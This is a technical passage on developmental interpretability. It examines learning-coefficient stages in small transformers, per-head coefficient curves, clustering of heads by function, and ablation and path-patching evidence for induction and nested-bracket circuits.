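| LM3 | −0.47 | −4.1 |
| LM4 | −0.40 | +8.6 |
| LM5 | −0.22 | +1.1 |
| LR2 | −0.42 | +28.0 |
| LR3 | −0.042 | −7.4 |
| LR4 | −0.037 | −32.8 |
| LR5 | −0.045 | +5.5 |

From step 900 to step 17,000, the language model's loss falls at nearly the same average rate in every stage, while the learning coefficient rises, falls and rises again. Plotted against log time, the loss is close to a straight line apart from a bump after LM3, so the boundaries at 6,500 and 8,500 steps can't be identified from the loss alone. The slowdown at 17,000 steps is larger, but the curve flattens gradually, with no obvious place for a boundary.

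In the regression run the loss starts to fall ten times more slowly at step 40,000, which is easy to see. Its rate then barely changes for the rest of training, even though the coefficient falls four times as fast in LR4 as in LR3 and finally turns upwards. (Curvature from the Hessian reveals only two of the four regression boundaries.)

Some of the learning coefficient's boundaries are firmer than others. Four of the eight are peaks or troughs, at 6,500 and 8,500 steps in the language run and at 40,000 and 320,000 in the regression run. The other four are plateaus within a continuing rise or fall, so whether they count as boundaries depends on the chosen tolerance. With a looser tolerance, the regression run gains candidate boundaries at 7,500, 23,000, 80,000 and 220,000 steps. However, similar divisions appear in runs with other random seeds.

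Essential dynamics, a method that uses neither the loss nor the coefficient, gives some support for the boundaries. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* explains that researchers record a model's outputs on a fixed set of inputs at every checkpoint, then use principal component analysis to reduce them to a path in a few dimensions. They look for places where the path briefly circles a fixed point. Random walks also produce curved paths, so researchers accept such a place only if it appears in several projections.

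The language model's path has two such points, at about 7,000 and 17,700 steps, close to the boundaries at 6,500 and 17,000. Around the first, the outputs are organized largely by whether the next token begins a new word, and around the second by induction patterns. The regression model's path has four, at about 2,500, 34,500, 106,000 and 169,000 steps. It stays near the second until about step 40,000 and near the third until about step 125,000, and these departure times match two of the learning coefficient's boundaries well. Nothing comparable happens near the boundary at 320,000.

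### Composition before the induction circuit works

Several changes in single components happen within these stages without producing a stage boundary. The earliest is in the language model, where the two heads that later become induction heads begin to read from first-layer heads long before they do any induction.

The evidence is a composition score, which measures how strongly a later head's keys depend on what an earlier head writes:

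C = ‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

W_OV is the product of the earlier head's output and value matrices, W_QK combines the later head's query and key matrices, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. C is zero if the later head's keys don't depend on anything the earlier head writes, and it can never exceed 1. For two unrelated heads in a 256-dimensional stream, C is about 1/√256, or 0.06, because random directions overlap a little.

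The heads that later become induction heads begin to compose with first-layer heads near the start of LM2, at about step 900. Some second-layer heads also attend more to the previous token during LM2, which probably helps with common sequences. The first-layer previous-token heads begin to form only after step 6,500, and prefix matching begins to rise after step 8,500. Later in training, the induction heads keep composing with the previous-token heads, while their composition scores with other first-layer heads drop. Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the foundations of the circuit are in place well before it has any measurable effect on outputs or attention patterns.

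The onset is close to the boundary at step 900, but the learning coefficient gives no reason to look for it there, because bigrams, common sequences and the use of position already account for that boundary. The loss doesn't help either, because a partly formed circuit reduces it very little. In the earlier two-head example with loss (1 − uv)², raising both strengths from 0 to 0.1 lowers the loss by only two per cent.

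A composition score depends only on the weights, so it can rise even if the connection has no effect on predictions. The score is therefore suitable for finding early signs of a circuit, but a high score doesn't show that the heads use the connection. In this case, the evidence that they do comes from the same heads later in training.

### Collapse in the regression model

Partway through LR2, the regression model's embedding matrix, which maps each token into the 64-dimensional residual stream, begins to collapse. Inputs take up four dimensions of token space and answers take up one more. During training the embedding partly loses one of these five dimensions and comes to represent inputs and answers in largely the same four. The weakest dimension accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variance just after the embedding at the start of LR2, and its share has halved by the end of training.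 The positional encoding changes similarly, and its change continues into LR3.

While the embedding collapses, the model is still learning to regress and its learning coefficient keeps rising, though more slowly from about the time the collapse begins. A rule that places boundaries where the slope is near zero finds one there only with a looser tolerance. In principle, losing a dimension should lower the coefficient. If the next matrix has 64 outputs, the 64 weights that multiply the lost dimension no longer matter, and if each had contributed 1/2, the coefficient would fall by 32.

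The model's behaviour also changes in the middle of LR2. At first it improves on the early examples of each context and gets worse on the later ones. From about step 23,000, the gain between the fourth and eighth examples stays constant, while the gain over the first four keeps growing until the end of the run. Between steps 1,000 and 4,000, the model's predictions for unusually large or small inputs shrink towards zero, and its predictions for moderately unusual inputs then recover. No boundary falls at any of these points under the standard tolerance, but a looser tolerance adds candidate boundaries, including one at step 23,000.

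Attention patterns harden during LR2 as well. The researchers measure this with a normalized entropy, which for a head choosing among k positions is

Ĥ = −(1/log₂ k) Σⱼ Aⱼ log₂ Aⱼ

where Aⱼ is the attention to position j. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores 1, and one that looks at a single position scores 0. Some heads end up near 0 and also look at the same relative positions whatever the content, for example always at the previous token or only at earlier answers. The researchers call this attention collapse. It could lower the learning coefficient if a head never attends to some token from any position, because the weights that process this token would then be idle. A head that always attends to the previous token doesn't qualify, since every token except the last gets its turn. The stages in the entropy curves line up closely with those in the coefficient.

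Layer-normalization collapse lasts longest. Layer normalization rescales the residual stream before a component reads it. Coordinate i becomes

γᵢ (zᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation) + βᵢ

with learned weights γᵢ and biases βᵢ. Between about 80,000 and 126,000 steps, within LR3, most of the weights in the output layer's normalization go to zero, and many of the output weights behind them do the same. The model then reads its answer from a handful of the 64 coordinates. In LR4 the collapse extends to earlier layers, above all to the normalization before the first attention layer, though it affects a smaller share of the weights there. This happened without weight decay or dropout, the usual techniques for pushing a network towards simpler solutions.

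The normalization weights in the earlier layers begin to change in LR2, before the output weights collapse, but reach small values later. The boundary at step 126,000 therefore marks a change in how far the collapse has spread, and no boundary marks when the earlier layers begin to change.

### Possible causes of the changes in the coefficient

By the researchers' count, a normalization weight of exactly zero makes D weights irrelevant in the following matrix, which has D outputs, and lowers the learning coefficient by D/2. But the normalization weight can itself move away from zero. This leaves one direction in which the loss rises, so the coefficient falls by at most (D − 1)/2. For the final output, where only one number counts, D is effectively 1 and the coefficient does not fall directly. The collapse there could still lower it indirectly, because earlier weights that write to the unread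 coordinates matter less.

The count also assumes that each weight had previously contributed a full 1/2. If every weight in the regression model did so, the model's learning coefficient would be about 25,000, but the estimate rises by only about 118 over the whole run. The argument plausibly explains why the coefficient falls in LR3 and LR4, but it cannot explain how far it falls.

Hoogland and colleagues point out that the theoretical argument requires weights that are exactly zero, while trained weights are only close to zero, and nobody knows how close they must be for the argument to apply. They offer the collapses as a source of intuition and do not claim to have shown that these cause the coefficient to fall. More generally, they describe the coincidence of stages and structural changes as suggestive evidence of a link between degeneracy and development, but not as proof that the link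 is causal. They report that most stages coincide with significant changes in structure or behaviour, but do not claim that every such change has its own stage, so the embedding collapse and the early composition between heads are compatible with their account.

The Bayesian trade-off between loss and complexity explains the stages where the learning coefficient rises better than those where it falls. In LM3, LR3 and LR4, both the loss and the coefficient fall. If we ignore constant terms, the later region has the lower free energy for any amount of data, so the trade-off does not explain why the change doesn't happen until step 6,500 or 40,000. The delay must come from how gradient descent moves through the weights.

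It is also unclear why plateaus in the coefficient should mark the end of a stage while the loss is still falling. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* offers the working hypothesis that the model has reached a critical point, where the gradient is zero, for only part of the data. The coefficient would respond to this while the loss on the rest continues to fall. The post says this hypothesis needs more theoretical work.

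*Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that researchers have so far matched changes in the coefficient to known events only after training, and have not used it to predict a transition. To test the causal claim more directly, researchers could freeze the regression model's normalization weights at their step 40,000 values, continue training, and check whether the coefficient still falls.

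## Boundaries in the learning coefficients of individual heads

Wang and colleagues returned to the language model with the stages LM1 to LM5 and drew a separate learning coefficient curve for each of its 16 heads. These curves also have turning points. In the original run, the coefficients of most heads begin to fall at about the same time as the whole-model coefficient. In some repeat runs, the coefficients of these heads still fall, but the whole-model coefficient does not.

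The researchers name heads by layer and position, counting both from zero, so head 0:5 is the sixth head of the first layer and head 1:6 is the seventh head of the second.

### Curves that start alike

The 16 curves look similar early in training and separate as training goes on. In the published plots, the estimates range from about 10 to 70 in the first layer and from about 10 to under 50 in the second. Heads that end up with the same function finish at similar values, and their curves have a similar overall shape and turn at similar steps.

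Ablation gives independent evidence that the heads start out doing similar things. At step 8,500, the heads that later become previous-token, current-token and induction heads still help predict simple multigrams. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) reports that, in a different setup, all heads first focus on the positions that matter most statistically and only later specialize in different patterns. The paper explains this with a simplified regression model in which nearly identical heads change together until one diverges. The order was the same with other optimizers, initialization scales and dataset sizes. These results concern attention patterns, but heads that learn the same thing should also have similar learning coefficients.

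### Sorting the heads by function

To test whether the shape of a head's curve is related to its function, Wang and colleagues classified the heads without using the curves. They identified the previous-token, induction and current-token heads by their attention. They sorted the rest by which 1,000 tokens, in 100,000 text samples, were most affected by ablating each head.

A program checked each of these tokens against four patterns in a fixed order and stopped at the first match:

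1. In an induction pattern, the next token completes a sequence that occurred earlier in the text, and the head attends to the matching place.
2. In a bracket pattern, the next token closes something that an earlier token opened, with correct nesting. This covers quotation marks and pairs such as "neither … nor" as well as ordinary brackets.
3. A skip n-gram is a common sequence with a gap, taken from a prepared list.
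4. An n-gram is a sequence without a gap. It counts if the text from the most-attended token to the next token occurs at least twice among the collected examples.

The fourth test is lenient, and the researchers compiled part of the third test's list by looking through the heads' own examples. The results still differ clearly between heads.

| Heads | Type | Typical material |
|---|---|---|
| 0:1, 0:4 | Previous-token | Proper nouns; dates and repeated spaces |
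| 0:5 | Current-token | Role not fully understood |
| 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6 | Multigram | N-grams, including prepositional phrases; some text after brackets or quotations |
| 0:7 | Multigram (brackets) | Nested brackets, sentence starts |
| 1:0, 1:1, 1:2, 1:4 | Multigram | Prices, comparisons, dates, news phrases |
| 1:3, 1:5 | Multigram (brackets) | "Neither … nor" and abbreviations; brackets and quotation marks |
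| 1:6, 1:7 | Induction | Repeated sequences |

Some labels are better supported than others. Bracket patterns explain 98 per cent of the tokens for head 1:5, but 43 per cent for 1:3 and only 23 per cent for 0:7. Reading through the unexplained tokens of 0:7, the researchers found many bracket-like cases that the program had missed, such as capitalized text between runs of spaces.

### Clustering the curves

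The next step was to group the heads by their curves alone. The main method, K-means, starts with a chosen number of clusters. It assigns each curve to the nearest cluster average, recomputes the averages and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The distance between two curves is the sum of their squared differences over all checkpoints.

K-means with three clusters divides the first layer's heads into the two previous-token heads, the current-token head and the five multigram heads. With two clusters, it divides the second layer's heads into the two induction heads and the six multigram heads. Both divisions match the functional types exactly. Randomly assigning heads to groups of these sizes would match the types in both layers about once in 4,700 attempts.

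Those odds make the method look somewhat better than it is, because Wang and colleagues chose the number of clusters by looking at the plots. The usual measures of cluster quality would not have led to the same choice. One of them, the Calinski–Harabasz index, compares the spread between clusters with the spread within them, and higher values are better. In the first layer it is 19.1 for two clusters, 10.5 for three, 20.2 for four and 15.6 for five, so the three-cluster division, which matches the head types, scores worst. The researchers consider such measures unreliable with only eight curves per layer. That is reasonable, but the main argument for three clusters is then that they match the head types.

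For each head, the researchers joined its weight-restricted curve on the training distribution to its curve on program code, then clustered the combined series. The agreement between the clusters and the head types therefore depends partly on the choice of data.

They also tried three other algorithms. Dynamic time warping lets one curve stretch in time to match another. Hierarchical clustering starts with single heads and merges them step by step. Shape-based clustering ignores a curve's height and scale.

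| Algorithm | First layer, three clusters | Second layer, two clusters |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | Matches the types | Matches the types |
| Time warping | 0:5 joins the previous-token heads; 0:6 and 0:7 split off | 1:3 and 1:5 join the induction heads |
| Hierarchical | 0:5 joins the previous-token heads; 0:6 and 0:7 split off | Matches the types |
| Shape-based | Matches the types | Matches the types |

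Shape-based clustering finds the same groups as K-means, so the match does not depend only on some heads having higher values than others. Time warping may have produced the odd result in the second layer by separating heads that apply rules from heads that memorize, since matching brackets and continuing repeated sequences both follow a simple rule. With three clusters, all four algorithms isolate the induction heads.

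Finer divisions partly agree with the ablation results. With four clusters in the second layer, every algorithm except the shape-based one pairs the bracket heads 1:3 and 1:5. But the algorithms also separate 1:1 and 1:2 from 1:0 and 1:4, which has no obvious basis in the ablation results. In the first layer, bracket head 0:7 is often grouped with 0:6, which mainly memorizes n-grams. The paper's text groups 0:0 with the previous-token and current-token heads when there are two clusters, but the cluster lists in the published figure put it with the multigram heads under every algorithm.

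As a stricter test, Wang and colleagues trained the model three more times with different random seeds and assigned the new heads to the shape-based clusters from the original run. This put all 24 second-layer heads in the right group. In the first layer it got 19 of 24 right, while calling every head a multigram head would have got 17. Four of the five errors came from one run, in which multigram heads were assigned to the current-token cluster. The curves identify induction heads reliably in this model, but are much less reliable for classifying first-layer heads.

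### Final values and memorized sequences

Multigram heads with higher learning coefficients at the end of training tend to have memorized more sequences. Wang and colleagues counted the distinct bracket patterns, skip n-grams and n-grams among the 1,000 tokens collected for each head. In the second layer, the heads with low final coefficients match brackets or do induction, while those with high ones memorize many separate phrases. This fits the interpretation of the coefficient as an amount of information, since a general rule is shorter to write down than a long list of exceptions.

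However, the count is only a rough measure of how much a head has memorized. It measures the variety in a fixed sample, so if a head has memorized 5,000 phrases, at most 1,000 of them can be counted. The comparison also includes only eleven multigram heads.

A high coefficient could also mean that the model depends more heavily on a head, whether or not the head stores more, and this explanation is harder to exclude. The final coefficients rank the heads in almost the same order as one kind of ablation does, so removing the heads with high coefficients does the most damage. At the settings used here, the estimate also rises when the loss becomes more sensitive to a weight, even if the exact coefficient stays the same.

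### A falling stage that some runs lack

In the original run, the whole-model coefficient falls slightly during LM3 (steps 6,500 to 8,500). Wang and colleagues report that some of their three additional runs have no such stage. But in every run, the coefficients of the multigram heads begin to fall after LM2. This is the clearest known case of a change in many heads that a boundary in the whole-model coefficient does not always mark.

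All four runs, including those without the falling stage, produced at least one previous-token head and one induction head. So an induction circuit can form without any fall in the whole-model coefficient.

The researchers describe the falls in words and plots without giving their size or the exact steps, which weakens the evidence. It is also less clear where LM2 ends in a run without LM3. "After LM2" presumably means around the same step as in the original run.

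The bigger difficulty is that Hoogland and colleagues report the opposite for the whole model. They trained the same architecture with five random seeds and found stages LM1 to LM4 in every run. The only variation they mention came later, when LM5 split into two further stages in three of the five runs.

One possible reason is the choice of runs. If LM3 is usually present but sometimes missing, five runs could all have it while a few others lack it. It is unclear whether the two sets of runs overlap.

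The estimator settings could also be responsible. Hoogland and colleagues used lower values of nβ and γ than Wang and colleagues and, at least for the original run, averaged more chains. If the chains are independent, averaging four instead of 20 makes the random error about 2.2 times as large. Resetting the random seed at each checkpoint reduces this problem, because neighbouring estimates then use the same batches and noise, so part of the error cancels when we compare them.

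The settings can even change the direction of a small movement, as an invented example shows. Suppose that twelve weights that each add u² to the loss stop mattering between two checkpoints, while four new weights that each add 10u² come into use. The formula for a single quadratic weight, applied to each weight separately, gives the following estimates:

| Settings | Each weight with u² | Each weight with 10u² | Net change |
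|---|---|---|---|
| nβ = 21.7, γ = 100 | 0.151 | 0.406 | −0.19 |
| nβ = 30, γ = 200 | 0.115 | 0.375 | +0.12 |

The stronger pull towards the checkpoint masks more of the shallow weights' contribution, so their disappearance has less effect on the coefficient. The fall in LM3 is less than 3 per cent of the coefficient's net rise over the run, which is small enough for such effects to matter.

There is direct evidence that this stage is sensitive. When Wang and colleagues measured the original model on various kinds of text, the fall flattened on many of them and moved to between steps 5,500 and 8,000 on the others. They think the higher nβ is a more likely cause of these changes than the text itself, though the new settings did not remove the fall in every case.

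The published results do not show which explanation is right. To find out, someone would have to apply both sets of settings to the same checkpoints from all the runs. This would take little compute with few chains for each estimate.

### How changes in several heads cancel

Even if some runs do lack the falling stage, the coefficients of individual heads can fall while the whole model's coefficient keeps rising. The whole-model curve can peak only where the combined slope reaches zero, and a turn in one head usually just bends the curve.

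This illustration uses invented numbers and assumes that the slopes of the heads' learning coefficients add. The coefficients of eleven heads, the number of multigram heads in the original run, first rise by 0.5 each per unit of log time and then fall by 0.4 each. Those of the other five heads keep rising at a constant rate.

| Rise of each of the other five heads | Total slope before | Total slope after | Whole-model curve afterwards |
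|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | +9.0 | −0.9 | Falls |
| 0.9 | +10.0 | +0.1 | Almost level |
| 1.0 | +10.5 | +0.6 | Keeps rising |

The eleven heads behave identically in all three cases, and the total slope always drops by 9.9. A modest difference in how fast the other five heads grow determines the outcome. The first case produces a falling stage. In the middle case, a rule that looks for slopes near zero finds a plateau if its tolerance is above 0.1. The last case produces no boundary.

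The bend would be easy to see if all eleven heads turned at once. If they turned one after another, each would lower the total slope by only 0.9, producing a gradual curve with no obvious place for a boundary.

Whether the heads cancel also depends on how many there are of each type. Two of the four runs have only one previous-token head and one induction head, which leaves 13 multigram heads and three others. To offset 13 heads that fall at 0.4 each, the other three must rise at more than 1.7 each. With two previous-token heads and two induction heads, 11 heads fall and the other five need to rise at only 0.88 each. If cancellation between heads explains the missing stage, we would expect it to be missing more often in runs with two of each, other things being equal.

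In a real model, the coefficients of the heads do not simply add, and other parts of the model can also offset changes in the heads. For example, a rise in the contribution of the embedding and output matrices could hide a fall in the contribution of the heads.

Some heads seem to take over work from others. At step 8,500, head 0:0 predicts "ago" in phrases such as "years ago", and head 1:0 apparently plays no part. By the end of training, 1:0 predicts "ago" in these phrases, and 0:0 predicts it only as the end of a word such as "Santiago". Similarly, 0:7 at first helps to complete comparisons with "than", and 1:1 later takes over. In such a transfer, one head needs less information and another needs more, while the model as a whole may need about as much as before. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* describes a related process, in which one head learns a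 new pattern and the remaining heads compensate. But these examples don't show that transfers caused the missing stage, since both involve only multigram heads and could have happened at any time after step 8,500.

The post *measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers* reports that the whole-model coefficient also decreases as the model finds more structured solutions, including specialized heads. The decrease may show up at the whole-model level because a model trained on a single narrow task has fewer changes elsewhere to offset it.

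### Ablation curves of the same heads

Wang and colleagues made a second set of curves for the 16 heads using ablation. At each checkpoint, they measured how much the loss rose when they replaced a head's output with zero, its average, or its output on another text. The third method, called resampling ablation, separated the head types best, but the methods differed so little that the researchers used averages for most of their other work.

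Several heads stand out in both their ablation scores and their learning coefficients. The ablation scores of the two previous-token heads and induction head 1:7 rise during LM4. The current-token head becomes more important from the end of LM2, peaks partway through LM4 and then declines. Induction head 1:6 is harder to recognize from its ablation score than from its learning coefficient.

Ablation scores distinguish head 0:0 from the other first-layer multigram heads better than learning coefficients do. Its ablation scores are far above theirs for most of training and settle near them only in LM5, and the curve has a different shape. Its learning coefficient is somewhat higher than theirs but follows a similar course.

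The head seems to be different because, at step 8,500, it spreads its attention over the single spaces in the preceding text. By the end of training it has largely stopped doing this and behaves like an ordinary multigram head. Ablation therefore reveals the head's unusual early role, while the learning coefficient better indicates what kind of head it becomes.

The two measurements can disagree because ablation removes a head's entire output, while the learning coefficient estimate depends on small changes to its weights. For example, suppose a weight has the trained value 0.1 and the loss rises by c(u − 0.1)² when it moves to u. Setting the weight to zero raises the loss by 0.05 nats if c = 5 and by 0.5 nats if c = 50. At the settings used for the heads, the estimated coefficient rises only from 0.30 to 0.47 as c goes from 5 to 50, and it can never exceed 0.5 for a single quadratic weight.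 A head that matters a great deal but uses few weights could therefore have a large ablation effect but an ordinary learning coefficient. It is unknown whether this happened with head 0:0.

Ablation also takes less compute, since it needs no sampling, but its results depend on what replaces the head's output. The curve for head 1:3 peaked at the boundary between LM2 and LM3 when the researchers set the head's output to zero, but not when they used the other two replacements.

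## Changes that appear only on selected data

The training text mixes many kinds of writing, so a head that matters mainly for one kind can change without much effect on its ordinary curve. Wang and colleagues measured the loss on narrower kinds of text. With all the weights free, they found almost nothing new on most of them, but they learned more when they restricted the weights as well as the data.

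### The same curve on most kinds of text

The researchers estimated the coefficient of the whole two-layer model on the Pile and on twelve other datasets. Two were general, WikiText (Wikipedia articles) and TinyStories (very simple stories). Four contained abstracts of papers in mathematics, physics, computer science and economics. Three contained web text in English, French and Spanish. The researchers used only languages written in the Latin alphabet because the model's 5,000 tokens represent other alphabets poorly. The last three datasets contained code in Python, C and HTML.

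Except on code, the curves look like the ordinary curve shifted up or down, so their peaks, troughs and plateaus stay at the same steps. Mathematics has the highest coefficient of the four sciences, followed by computer science, physics and economics, an order that did not surprise the researchers. A curve's height reflects how strongly small changes to the weights affect the loss on that kind of text, but it doesn't show when the model changed.

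There are small departures from this pattern, but none adds a stage that the ordinary curve lacks. On the scientific abstracts, the fall in LM3 is deeper than on the training text and continues further into LM4. LM3 also flattens or moves slightly on various collections, though the estimator settings may explain this.

A likely reason is that predicting all ordinary prose requires much the same abilities. Stories, encyclopedia articles and abstracts all contain common word pairs, set phrases and recurring names, so a change that helps the model predict one usually helps it predict the others. Changes in different heads can also offset each other. On code, for example, some heads have higher coefficients than on the training text and others have lower ones, and a measurement over all the weights combines the two.

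The whole-model curve looks visibly different when measured on code, and the formation of the induction heads stands out more. This is consistent with programs being repetitive, but the curve does not show which head is responsible or whether the two induction heads form together.

### Two induction heads on code

Wang and colleagues estimated each head's coefficient on code and plotted its percentage difference from the same head's coefficient on the training text. In the second layer, the induction heads had higher coefficients on code, as expected, and heads that memorize phrases uncommon in code had lower ones.

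The two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, have nearly identical coefficients on the training text at the end of training, but on code the coefficient for 1:6 is clearly higher. The researchers inferred that 1:6 had specialized in the kinds of repetition found in code. To check, they ablated each head and read the passages where the loss rose most. The passages for 1:6 contained more punctuation and special characters, while those for 1:7 looked more like natural language. This check is useful because the researchers chose the passages by their loss, not by whether they were code.

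One suggestion is that code in the training data may have shaped head 1:6. The measurements fit this, but they would also fit a head that became slightly better at punctuation for some other reason and was then useful for code. Training the same model without code and checking whether its induction heads still diverge would help separate the two explanations.

On code, both heads' coefficients rise to a peak and then fall, but 1:7 peaks several thousand steps before 1:6. In the whole-model coefficient, the formation of both heads falls within a single stage, LM4.

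The in-context learning score does not separate heads 1:6 and 1:7 either, since in the intact model it falls only once, as the induction heads form. To measure each head's contribution, Wang and colleagues ablated one of the two at every checkpoint and recomputed the score. With 1:7 ablated, most of the remaining induction has to come from 1:6, and vice versa.

| Head ablated | Induction head still working | When the score falls |
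|---|---|---|
| 1:6 | 1:7 | Around the earlier peak, that of 1:7 on code |
| 1:7 | 1:6 | Around the later peak, that of 1:6 on code |
| Neither | Both | One fall, ending near the peak of their joint coefficient |

The joint coefficient in the last row comes from an estimate on code with both heads free.

Two separate falls can easily look like one. Suppose that each head lowers the score by the same amount along an S-shaped (logistic) curve against log time, and that the middle 80 per cent of each fall takes one doubling of the step count. The sum then has only one steepest point as long as the midpoints are less than about 0.6 doublings apart. Midpoints at steps 10,000 and 14,000 are 0.49 doublings apart, so the two falls would merge into one, although 4,000 steps separate them. (These numbers are invented, and real heads need not contribute equally or independently.)

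The joint coefficient has the same drawback. When both heads are freed, the measurement matches the behaviour of the intact model, but it has one peak where the separate curves have two. So although the larger block helps to detect an interaction between heads, it can hide a difference in their timing.

The ablation check makes it unlikely that the stagger is an accident of sampling, because ablation involves no random changes to the weights. The evidence is still thin. The researchers matched peaks to falls by eye on plots and gave no exact steps or margins of error. A fall can last thousands of steps, so it may coincide with a peak only loosely. Of the three additional training runs, only one produced two induction heads, so at most one other run could show the same stagger. Prefix-matching scores would be a good further test because they use random tokens and don't depend on either head's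 preference for code or prose.

### A one-layer model as the data

The second case starts from a hypothesis about how the two layers cooperate. A single head can predict a simple sequence, but a longer or nested one may require a first-layer head to prepare information for a second-layer head. Hoogland and colleagues had found that the two-layer model behaves first like a model with no attention layers and then like a one-layer model. It begins to differ from a one-layer model around LM3, so Wang and colleagues expected the layers to start cooperating then. They also suspected that this cooperation would displace some of what the heads had learned about simple sequences.

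The researchers replaced the true next tokens with the predictions of a one-layer transformer because no ordinary collection of text contains only sequences that such a model can predict.

Even when all the weights are free, this kind of comparison brings out particular stages better than most text collections do. A reference model with no attention layers highlights the stage in which the model learns bigrams, and a one-layer reference highlights the stage in which it learns multigrams. The finding that Wikipedia text and French add little is therefore specific to those datasets.

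For individual heads, the curves measured against the one-layer model resemble the ordinary curves early in training but diverge from them around LM3. In LM3, the coefficients of the first-layer multigram heads begin to fall, while those of the second-layer multigram heads keep rising. The second-layer coefficients start to fall in LM5, but much less steeply.

The ordinary coefficients of multigram heads also begin to fall at about this time, so a fall alone would not show that a head had stopped handling simple sequences in particular. The researchers therefore compared the two measurements by their percentage difference. The heads with the largest relative decline included the previous-token, current-token and induction heads, which makes sense, since these heads had switched from simple sequences to other tasks.

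The first-layer multigram heads were unexpectedly in the same group, even though ablation shows that they are mainly involved in multigrams throughout training. Wang and colleagues concluded that these heads stop handling some simple sequences and begin to support heads in the second layer. They call this interaction the multigram circuit.

The falling coefficients alone are weak evidence for this. In an appendix, the researchers say they prefer not to call a falling coefficient "forgetting", because the word's precise meaning is unclear. They point to earlier theoretical work in which quantities like the coefficient set an upper limit on how much information the network's activations carry about its input. The activations don't necessarily carry less information when that limit falls.

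The published decline could also come partly from a growing slope in the loss at the checkpoints, which might differ between the layers. Once the two-layer model has learned to do better than the one-layer model, its weights no longer minimize the distance between the two models' predictions. Some small changes to the weights would bring the predictions closer together again, and if the sampler reaches them, the estimate goes down. For example, a single weight u that adds u² to the loss has an estimate of 0.115 at the settings used for the heads. If the loss is u² − 0.2u instead, it slopes downward at the checkpoint and the estimate is about −0.007, although the curvature is the same. This makes the evidence from other methods more important.

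### Evidence that the layers cooperate

Jesse Hoogland, a co-author of the paper, told Daniel Filan (2024) in episode 38.2 of the podcast AXRP that an apparent movement of information from the first layer to the second is a signal that "can set you off". The researchers then used ablations and composition scores to look directly for cooperation between the layers.

At the end of training, ablating first-layer head 0:7 damages many of the same predictions as ablating the second-layer bracket head 1:5, but at step 8,500 it damaged a different set. Head 1:5 attends mainly to the opening bracket that needs closing, while 0:7 spreads its attention more widely. This is consistent with 0:7 collecting information about the surrounding text that 1:5 then uses, but the two heads could also help with the same brackets independently.

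The composition scores between first-layer and second-layer multigram heads fall during LM2. In LM4 they begin to rise, while the scores between first-layer multigram heads and induction heads begin to fall. Each first-layer multigram head's scores with the second-layer multigram heads rise and fall almost together.

Chance is unlikely to explain why these scores turn at the same time in so many pairs of heads, but scores near the level expected of two unrelated heads do not establish a strong connection. That level is 0.06, and in the published plots the axes for the first-layer multigram heads are marked from 0.02 to 0.08.

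The current-token head, 0:5, composes much more strongly with the second-layer multigram heads towards the end of LM4, then much more weakly early in LM5. It might temporarily belong to the same circuit, or it might supply something unrelated.

Path patching gives the most direct evidence, because it tests whether information passing from one group of heads to another affects the predictions. Wang and colleagues made sentences with two kinds of brackets. In the simple kind, the model has to close a parenthesis. In the nested kind, the parenthesis contains a quotation, so the model has to close the quotation mark before the bracket. They then proceeded as follows:

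1. They ran the model with the outputs of all the first-layer multigram heads replaced by their averages, and saved the output that head 1:5 produced under these conditions.
2. They ran the undamaged model on the same sentences, but replaced the output of 1:5 with the saved one.
3. They measured how much the loss on the closing symbols rose.

In the second run, the first-layer heads still send their normal outputs everywhere else. Any rise in the loss must therefore come from the information that head 1:5 did not receive in the first run, either directly or through its effect on the rest of that head's input.

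Fully ablating head 1:5 sharply raises the loss on closing brackets. Cutting off its input from the first-layer multigram heads also raises the loss on nested brackets, starting around when the researchers expected those heads to change roles. On simple brackets, cutting off this input raises the loss somewhat during LM4 but has only a small effect by the end of LM5.

This difference suggests that, at the end of training, 1:5 can close a parenthesis alone but depends on the first layer when something is nested inside the parentheses. General disruption cannot be the whole explanation. Replacing the outputs of five heads with averages gives 1:5 an unusual input, which might disrupt whatever it does, but that should also hurt performance on simple brackets, and it hardly does. Nested sentences could still be more fragile for some other reason, such as having two symbols to track. The paper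 says only that nested brackets "may" require coordination.

The experiment also cannot show how much of the help came from head 0:7, because it removed all five first-layer multigram heads at once. Patching each head separately would answer this. Brackets are only a small part of what multigram heads do, and nobody has shown by path patching that the other second-layer heads need the first layer for dates, prices or news phrases.

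As far as the researchers know, this is the first circuit for nested brackets found in a transformer trained on natural language. In the interview with Filan, Hoogland called it "every bit as fundamental as the induction circuit", but one training run is limited evidence for that claim. For the three additional runs, Wang and colleagues published curves on the training text and on code, but no comparison with a one-layer model. Induction heads, by contrast, appear in every run and in many other models. Hoogland also said the group still did not fully understand this small model.

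### How a function can move without changing the loss

If first-layer heads stop handling simple sequences, the model either gets worse at predicting them or predicts them in another way. It does the latter with "years ago", which moves from head 0:0 to head 1:0, and with comparisons using "than", which move from 0:7 to 1:1.

Both examples fit the idea that the prediction of simple sequences moves out of the first layer, but they rest on lists of the 1,000 tokens that each head affects most, made at two checkpoints. A token can drop off such a list because the head has stopped predicting it, or because the head now affects 1,000 other tokens more. The lists also do not show when the move happened between steps 8,500 and 50,000, or whether it was gradual. Hoogland reports having verified such moves in "a handful of cases".

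A move like this can leave little trace in the loss because the outputs of heads add up, so two heads can each supply part of the evidence for the same token. Suppose that "ago" competes with a single alternative. Let a be the advantage that 0:0 gives it and b the advantage that 1:0 gives it, both acting directly on the final prediction. The loss when "ago" is correct is then

log(1 + e^(−(a + b)))

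and depends only on the sum. If the sum stays at 3 while the contribution moves from one head to the other, the results are:

| a (head 0:0) | b (head 1:0) | Loss | Loss without 0:0 | Loss without 1:0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.049 | 0.693 | 0.049 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.049 | 0.201 | 0.201 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.693 |

The loss on this token stays the same throughout, while the two ablation scores swap. To see the move, a researcher has to restrict the measurement to one head and to suitable data, or ablate the head and look at individual tokens. Selecting only text that contains "years ago" would not help if all the weights were free, because the whole model predicts the phrase equally well before and after. Measuring one head on all the training text would not help much either, because the phrase is too rare.

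If the loss on "ago" is flat in this direction, something else must drive the move, such as other predictions that improve when 0:0 no longer handles the phrase. Any fall in the total loss would then come from those improvements and would not show that "ago" had moved.

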